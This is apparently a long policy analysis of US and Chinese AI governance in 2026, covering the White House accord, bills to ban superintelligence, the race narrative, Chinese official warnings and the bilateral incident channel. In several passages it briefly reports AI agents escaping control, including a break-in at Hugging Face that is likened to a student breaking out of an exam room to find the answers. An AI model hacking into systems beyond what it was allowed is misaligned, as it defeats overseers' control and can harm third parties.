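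These losses of control were small, since people noticed and stopped them, but they were the first to be reported in newspapers. They could not have caused the turn to vetting, because Trump had signed the June order before the break-in. Washington first restrained its companies because it feared that people might misuse the models, and only later had to consider what the models might do on their own.

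### September's warnings

Early in September a researcher at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could endanger humanity's survival. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to slow down, or "pace the frontier". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still wanted the United States and its partners to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, because a lead would give them the "breathing room" to slow down safely. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner had proposed the same plan to lead first and slow down later.

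Democrats in Congress asked the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess and pass safeguards. Johnson replied that rushed rules would mean losing the race to China. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Senator Ted Cruz said of killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots." Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote that the only protection the country needed from runaway AI was a strong and smart president.

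All of them could reach this conclusion without denying the danger. In the earlier illustration of a race, a state keeps racing if it thinks losing to its rival is about as bad as losing control, and Cruz came close to saying that. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the American government does consider AI risky but puts competition first whenever officials think about China.

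### The accord of September 29

Two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out what each company promised:

- controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use
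- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The controls must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways, which fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face. Fear of losing control therefore appeared in an official document within about three months of the incident.

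It had not produced much compulsion. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a shift towards lighter regulation, the opposite direction from the June order. If VandeHei's account of the NSA is right, the heavier system continued out of public view.

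On December 3 officials and the companies agreed that by December 31 each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the board committees aim to hold their first reviews by then. These steps concern how carefully companies develop AI, and nothing in the accord limits how capable they may make their systems or how fast they may build them.

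In October Trump also created a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes studying whether the law should require companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency.

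### What Washington means by "Super Intelligence"

On the day the accord was signed, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, defines the new term as the technologies that an existing statute already calls artificial intelligence, which may include software as ordinary as a spam filter. The accord's title is therefore not evidence that the American government now expects superintelligence.

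The order was meant to improve AI's image. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and a Quinnipiac poll had found that 71% of respondents wanted stricter safeguards and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changed no statute and placed no duties on companies, although the order did tell the president's science adviser to draft a new legal definition for Congress.

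So official uses of the phrase since September 2026 are not evidence of belief in ASI. Trump's prediction at the ceremony that there would be a winner, a loser and "probably" no second place is slightly better evidence, because it resembles the idea of a decisive advantage. But he has said similar things about AI in general, and he has not set chip policy as if the next few years were a contest for survival.

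### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Some members of Congress do use "superintelligence" in its usual sense. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risks from AI, had advised Sanders on the bill. Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026) explains that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The article's main objection, given in its title, is that the listed traits would cover systems already in use.

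The bill, which has not become law, is the only American measure under discussion that would restrain development itself because of what the technology might do. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would restrict work that Anthropic's Claude increasingly leads. Trump could veto either bill, and an override would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so neither is likely to become law while he opposes it.

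### The NSA and cryptography

The most direct reported attempt to stop AI research came from the intelligence services. VandeHei reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report of the same request.

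On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop attacks. But they announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP inferred that their tests were continuing.

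In September the heads of both companies had wanted the whole field to slow down. A company can, without contradiction, favour a general slowdown and refuse to stop alone. The same reasoning makes governments reluctant to pause.

The NSA's request shows that fear of a rival can lead a government to restrain its own side. Intelligence officials worried partly that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption, and the companies are responsible for their own security. The NSA seems to have concluded that some results are safer if nobody produces them. A government might apply the same reasoning to superintelligence. But cryptography users could also be moved quickly to newer standards, and no comparable upgrade would protect a country from a stolen superintelligence.

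### Who promoted the race with China

Rivalry with China appears to be behind most of these measures, so it matters whether officials formed their view of that rivalry independently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has argued that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He and three co-authors trace how technology companies used the story to get what they wanted from government, in a study that one of the co-authors summarises in Transformer.

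In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the military, cited China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an open secret in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

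*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same argument in Congress. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China, while OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". By September 2026, Altman wanted a slower pace, and Republican leaders used the industry's old argument against him.

The study shows persuasively who gained from the story, as Robert Cooper of DARPA once gained from fear of Japan. It is less convincing about the chip controls, which cost American chipmakers sales in the world's largest market. Transformer attributes the controls more to officials, think tanks and donors worried about AGI, some of whom were probably sincere. One of the donors it names, Open Philanthropy, is also Transformer's main funder. Lobbying has also supported warnings about the dangers of AI. Anthropic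 was spending $1.1 million a month on lobbying by late 2025 and gave $20 million to a group that wants stricter oversight. Trump's adviser David Sacks accused the company of "fear-mongering" to capture the regulators.

Others, who were not responding to the study, think the rivalry is real. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that groups linked to China had tried to steal or copy the best American models. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security doubts that Beijing would seek a negotiated solution to the danger of uncontrollable AI, particularly while it is behind. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, says that "you cannot do safety from second place". Her company has an interest in the answer, but the attempted thefts are harder to dismiss. American alarm also began with an actual Chinese government plan, issued in 2017, to lead the world in AI by 2030.

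A country can want to lead in AI, or steal a rival's models, without racing to superintelligence. There is strong evidence of ordinary rivalry but only thin evidence that China was racing to superintelligence when Washington adopted its controls. In the 1940s the United States raced to get an atomic bomb before Germany, which was not seriously trying to build one. Rendall and colleagues fear a worse outcome this time, because even if China is not racing, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it is.

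## China and its talks with Washington, 2017–2026

China's government made AI a matter of national power in July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan departed from neutrality five years before the American chip controls, though a government could adopt such a plan without believing in superintelligence. It is less clear whether Beijing has since started racing towards superintelligence, is ignoring the possibility, or is preparing to restrain it.

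### Spreading AI through the economy

China's main AI programme today is AI Plus, which the State Council launched in August 2025. Cowhig's *2026* (2026) describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. Its targets are for how widely AI is used, and none specifies how capable the best model should be. Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026) gives them as 70% penetration of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. One of the programme's six parts covers manufacturing, farming and services. Another covers science and includes automated research and development, which could eventually help AI to improve itself.

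Chinese leaders think AI matters for more than business. In May 2026 Yu Xiaohui, president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, published an article on AI competition, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. Yu (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping has led two Politburo study sessions on AI, and calls AI's rapid development a "strategic question" for the country.

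Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in January 2026 that countries competing in AI are running a marathon with a blurred finish line. According to Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times, Wu expects the winner to be the country that spreads AI most efficiently, regardless of which country makes the breakthroughs. A government that agreed with Wu would have little reason to start a crash programme, but it would also be slow to see the danger if the military argument turned out to be right.

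### Evidence for and against a Chinese race

This emphasis on everyday use fits Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that Americans largely created the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Beijing is racing, as does Lifland's group.

Chinese companies also give away some of their best models. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, point proudly to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download, and call it the largest open-source model in the world. A government that expected its best models to bring lasting military dominance would probably stop companies from publishing them. Still, publishing makes sense for a country that is behind, because it wins users from American firms, and Beijing could end the practice once a model seemed too valuable to share.

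People who do see a race point to the copying of American models. American officials have alleged attempted thefts, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, of passing its users' requests to Claude. *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026) reports that these requests included Chinese military surveillance images and confidential information from Chinese technology companies. If the accusation is true, a leading Chinese developer was relying on an American model even for material that Beijing would badly want to keep from Americans, which looks more like a struggle to keep up than a secret attempt to get ahead.

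Chinese developers' statements about self-improving AI are better evidence of a race. *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet ASI. Others expect large effects over a longer period. In November 2025, Chen Deli of DeepSeek told an audience in Wuzhen that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years, according to Vedomosti.

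These are the ambitions of companies, and they do not show what the Party wants. Chinese companies can copy a method that works for Anthropic without an order from Beijing. The state may also be holding back because it has too few chips, and if so, it could start racing once it has more.

The two sides of this dispute disagree less than they seem to. China can lack any plan for superintelligence and still be determined not to fall behind the United States. If American companies are using AI to build better AI, a country that follows six months behind them will develop the same capabilities, even if its leaders never set out to. So the fact that China isn't racing to build superintelligence should reassure Americans who fear that Beijing will suddenly win, but it should do little to reassure people who fear losing control of AI, because a country that is following could also have an accident.

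### How official warnings changed in 2026

The Chinese government was already insisting on safe and controllable AI in February 2023, as Kommersant's *Министр госбезопасности Китая заявил об опасностях ИИ для страны* (2026) notes. The worry then could have been chatbots that produced forbidden opinions. In 2026, official and semi-official texts began to discuss machines that people might not be able to control.

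One of the earliest was an interview in the Party's main newspaper, 人民日报 (2026), or People's Daily. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that it would be better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush into irreversible danger. Developers now teach models human values mainly through people's feedback, and Zeng thought this would very probably fail with a superintelligence. China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), in February. Zeng spoke as a scientist and did not commit the government to anything, but editors at the People's Daily would hardly have printed an argument that the leadership had forbidden.

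At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, Xi asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think. One of his four proposals was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable, and another was to drive development through innovation. Xi has more authority than anyone else in China, so other officials can safely repeat this language, but it is general enough to support almost any policy.

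A week later Qiushi's website published a much more specific commentary, prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026) compares OpenAI's agents to a student who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. It cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that people will lose control of AI completely, and concludes that the risk is real and no longer science fiction. It still rejects any refusal to develop AI and does not conclude that China should slow down. It blames the break-in on an American system that leaves safety to the market. A commentary on the website carries less weight than an article in the journal itself, and this one was partly an attack on a rival.

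### The spy chief's article

On September 13 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in China Cyberspace, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* calls it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet. Chen wrote that hostile use of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", by which he meant the Party's hold on power.

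Chen said enemies might spread political rumours through faked videos and large numbers of automated accounts. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told the New York Times that, for example, a false video of Xi making an announcement could cause chaos before anyone corrected it, according to Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*. Chen also worried about spying and attacks on infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

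The article appeared a day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, but Chen did not mention the idea. He also did not discuss threats to humanity's survival, according to Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*. He called AI a new front in the competition between great powers and argued that the American war with Iran had shown its importance in battle. He proposed tighter Party control and independence in key technologies, including advanced chips.

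Chen runs China's main intelligence and secret police ministry, so the article is strong evidence of how that ministry sees AI. It shows fear of what rivals could do with AI, which gives China a reason to build its own. This fits Nathan Sears's theory, in which fear of a rival crowds out concern about the shared danger.

### Qiushi and the "intelligence explosion"

Two months later, on November 16, the Party's journal Qiushi went further than Chen, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

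The journal Qiushi is a more important platform than its website or a regulator's magazine, and its main readers include Party officials, so the warning is harder to dismiss as propaganda for foreigners. But an article in the journal is not a Politburo decision, and some readers took this one as the journal's own opinion. Some also read the term 智能爆发 more loosely as a burst of intelligence, which need not mean recursive self-improvement. The article did not call for slower development.

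Government advisers were still arguing against a slowdown in December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fear is no reason to limit it. sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* adds that Gao would restrict only systems that might exceed their designed limits or change their own goals. If Qiushi's warning is correct, the most advanced systems are the most likely to change their goals, so Gao's exception would apply to superintelligence.

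China has a reason to issue such warnings even if its leaders do not believe them. It is behind, so a general slowdown would hurt the United States more. Trump accused China of this motive in September, telling reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading". But if Beijing only wanted to slow the Americans down, Chen would probably not have ignored Amodei's appeal the day after it appeared, and Qiushi would probably have called for a slowdown. More likely, Chinese leaders have begun to take loss of control seriously as a risk to manage but do not yet see it as a reason to stop.

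### Export controls and a world organisation

On October 16, after Beijing's earlier warnings, the commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The controls concern who may have Chinese AI more than how powerful it may become. AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (October 2026) explains that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

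The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and promised that most AI technology could still be exported freely. The draft is still assertive, because it would let Beijing deny its technology to other countries, as Washington does with chips. It is also hard to reconcile with Xi's complaint that some governments define national security too broadly. The draft may be an early sign that China's leaders think some models are too valuable to give away. If they later applied it to new open-source releases, the argument that China is not racing would be much weaker.

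China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. At the Shanghai conference in July, 29 countries signed up as founding members, according to Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026). The state magazine describes it as a platform for consultation and shared benefits. China also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, as well as weather-warning and farming systems.

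None of this would limit what a frontier developer may build. The organisation could eventually host negotiations about superintelligence, and Zeng Yi has called for an international institution with real power to coordinate safety. For now, the organisation seems more likely to improve China's relations with other countries. The United States is unlikely to join any such effort while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as he put it in Shenzhen in November.

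### Beijing in May, Washington in September

The two governments have made more progress with each other than through any world body. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. 肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, describe this as a resumption of official talks. Their institution, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, had held 14 unofficial meetings with Brookings since October 2019. In July, according to Kommersant, the two governments planned their first consultations between agencies on AI safety since Trump's return to office.

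Xi came to Washington in late September, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. At the White House he told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, Moneycontrol reported. At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the White House's name for the talks. Washington uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean simply AI, so the two countries had not agreed to discuss ASI in particular. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government's text still uses "AI".

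Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow down. "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," he told reporters. He put the American lead at a year or more and did not want to share technology with a country that was behind. 80,000 Hours measured the lead at about half that. Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that a clear leader is best placed to pause, but Trump treated the American lead as a reason not to.

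### Shenzhen in November

Relations were less friendly in the weeks before the next meeting. In mid-November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates among the partners. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed closed and exclusive groups. The American rule on rented chips followed on November 16, the day Qiushi published its warning, and Beijing threatened countermeasures on November 17.

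Trump and Xi nevertheless had a warm, hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, which covered trade, Iran and Taiwan as well as AI. Trump told NBC News afterwards that they both thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a "minimal" level. B.T.'s *Trump* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not got into definitions. The next day he announced "joint guardrails".

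That same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only concrete example. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He added that the United States must stay ahead because Chinese models are dangerous and American ones are the best defence against them (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

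Beijing's account is shorter. Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called on both sides to communicate and coordinate more against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it does not mention a rule for military AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange by November | The countries agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November |
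| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Slowing down (September) | Trump: no brakes | Nothing in the published text on the dialogue or the channel |
| Safety (November) | Trump: "joint guardrails", undefined | Coordinate against risks; keep AI under human control |
| Military AI (November) | Bessent: humans always involved | Not mentioned |

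*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) sets the two September texts side by side. They match almost word for word, so officials had evidently negotiated them. The November accounts share little beyond a general wish for safety, which suggests that the leaders discussed AI without settling on a text. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement contains the agreement Bessent described.

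The difference does not prove Bessent wrong. In November 2024 Xi had agreed with President Biden that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and extending that rule to other major military actions would be a natural next step. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* makes this comparison and asks what the new rule would require. A commander might have to approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has chosen between these very different limits.

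### What the incident channel would need

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and damaged Chinese hospitals, Beijing might reasonably mistake the accident for an attack. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a line to Beijing in place before any such crisis.

The need is greater because each government already blames the other's models. Chen named American systems as a threat to China's infrastructure, and Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese systems. After a real incident, officials who think this way would suspect the other country before they had any evidence.

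Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that before such a channel could work, each government would need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to handle the reports. He thought an obvious trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites or other systems in either country.

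Others would set the threshold higher or divide the cases differently. Kyle Chan expects China and the United States to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks that anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

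The United States has not completed even the first of Triolo's steps, since a reporting law is still only a subject for Trump's task force to study. Even an honest government might have had nothing to report in time about the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had missed it. Governments also have an incentive to keep quiet, since a government that warns its rival reveals what its country's best systems can do and how they failed. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information shared through it.

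In September, Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency procedure for notifying each other of serious incidents. VOA reported that it was not working by mid-November and that senior officials were still relying on direct contact. Days later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one. The mechanism's scope and operation were unclear.

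### What the talks oblige anyone to do

Neither government has published anything that requires it to slow its AI research, cap the power of its models or admit inspectors. The September texts commit both to talk and to set up a channel, but include no penalties for failing to do so. The November understanding on military AI is weaker still. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side has explained how it would work in practice or how anyone would monitor it.

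Military plans have not visibly changed either. On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may simply follow a machine's recommendation. The machine would then have made the decision, even with a human involved as Bessent's rule requires.

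Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to make concessions. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, read Chen's article as a warning that China treats safety talks as a contest with an adversary and will never trade political security for an international agreement.

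Supporters answer that the talks can be useful without trust. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du make this case in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They accept that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and will not slow down, but argue that each has its own reasons to want AI-enabled cyber incidents contained before they spread through shared software and third countries. Neither has to share its best models to cooperate on this.

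Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start even smaller, with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. McGuire, despite his doubts, agrees that talks could help both governments understand the dangers. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing saw the September working groups as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two presidents.

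The supporters are right that a modest channel could prevent a war over an accident, and that would justify the effort. But the channel would not change the reasons to race. Even if the race is an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same, Beijing has no grounds to expect restraint from Washington, which has said it will not slow down. Sharing details of accidents might slowly change this by making both governments more afraid of their own systems. But a run of minor incidents, each reported and contained, could instead convince them that they had the problem under control.

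The dialogue promised for November should have been the first test. Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would use the talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. The leaders discussed AI, but neither Global Times nor The Straits Times mentions a separate session of the dialogue in its account of the meeting, so it is unclear whether one took place.

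Trump and Xi may discuss AI again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump says Xi will attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Their trade truce expires on January 10, so tariffs will take up some of the time they could spend on AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests judging these summits by whether officials can turn the leaders' promises into arrangements that work without the leaders' involvement. By early December, the incident channel still depended on senior officials calling one another.
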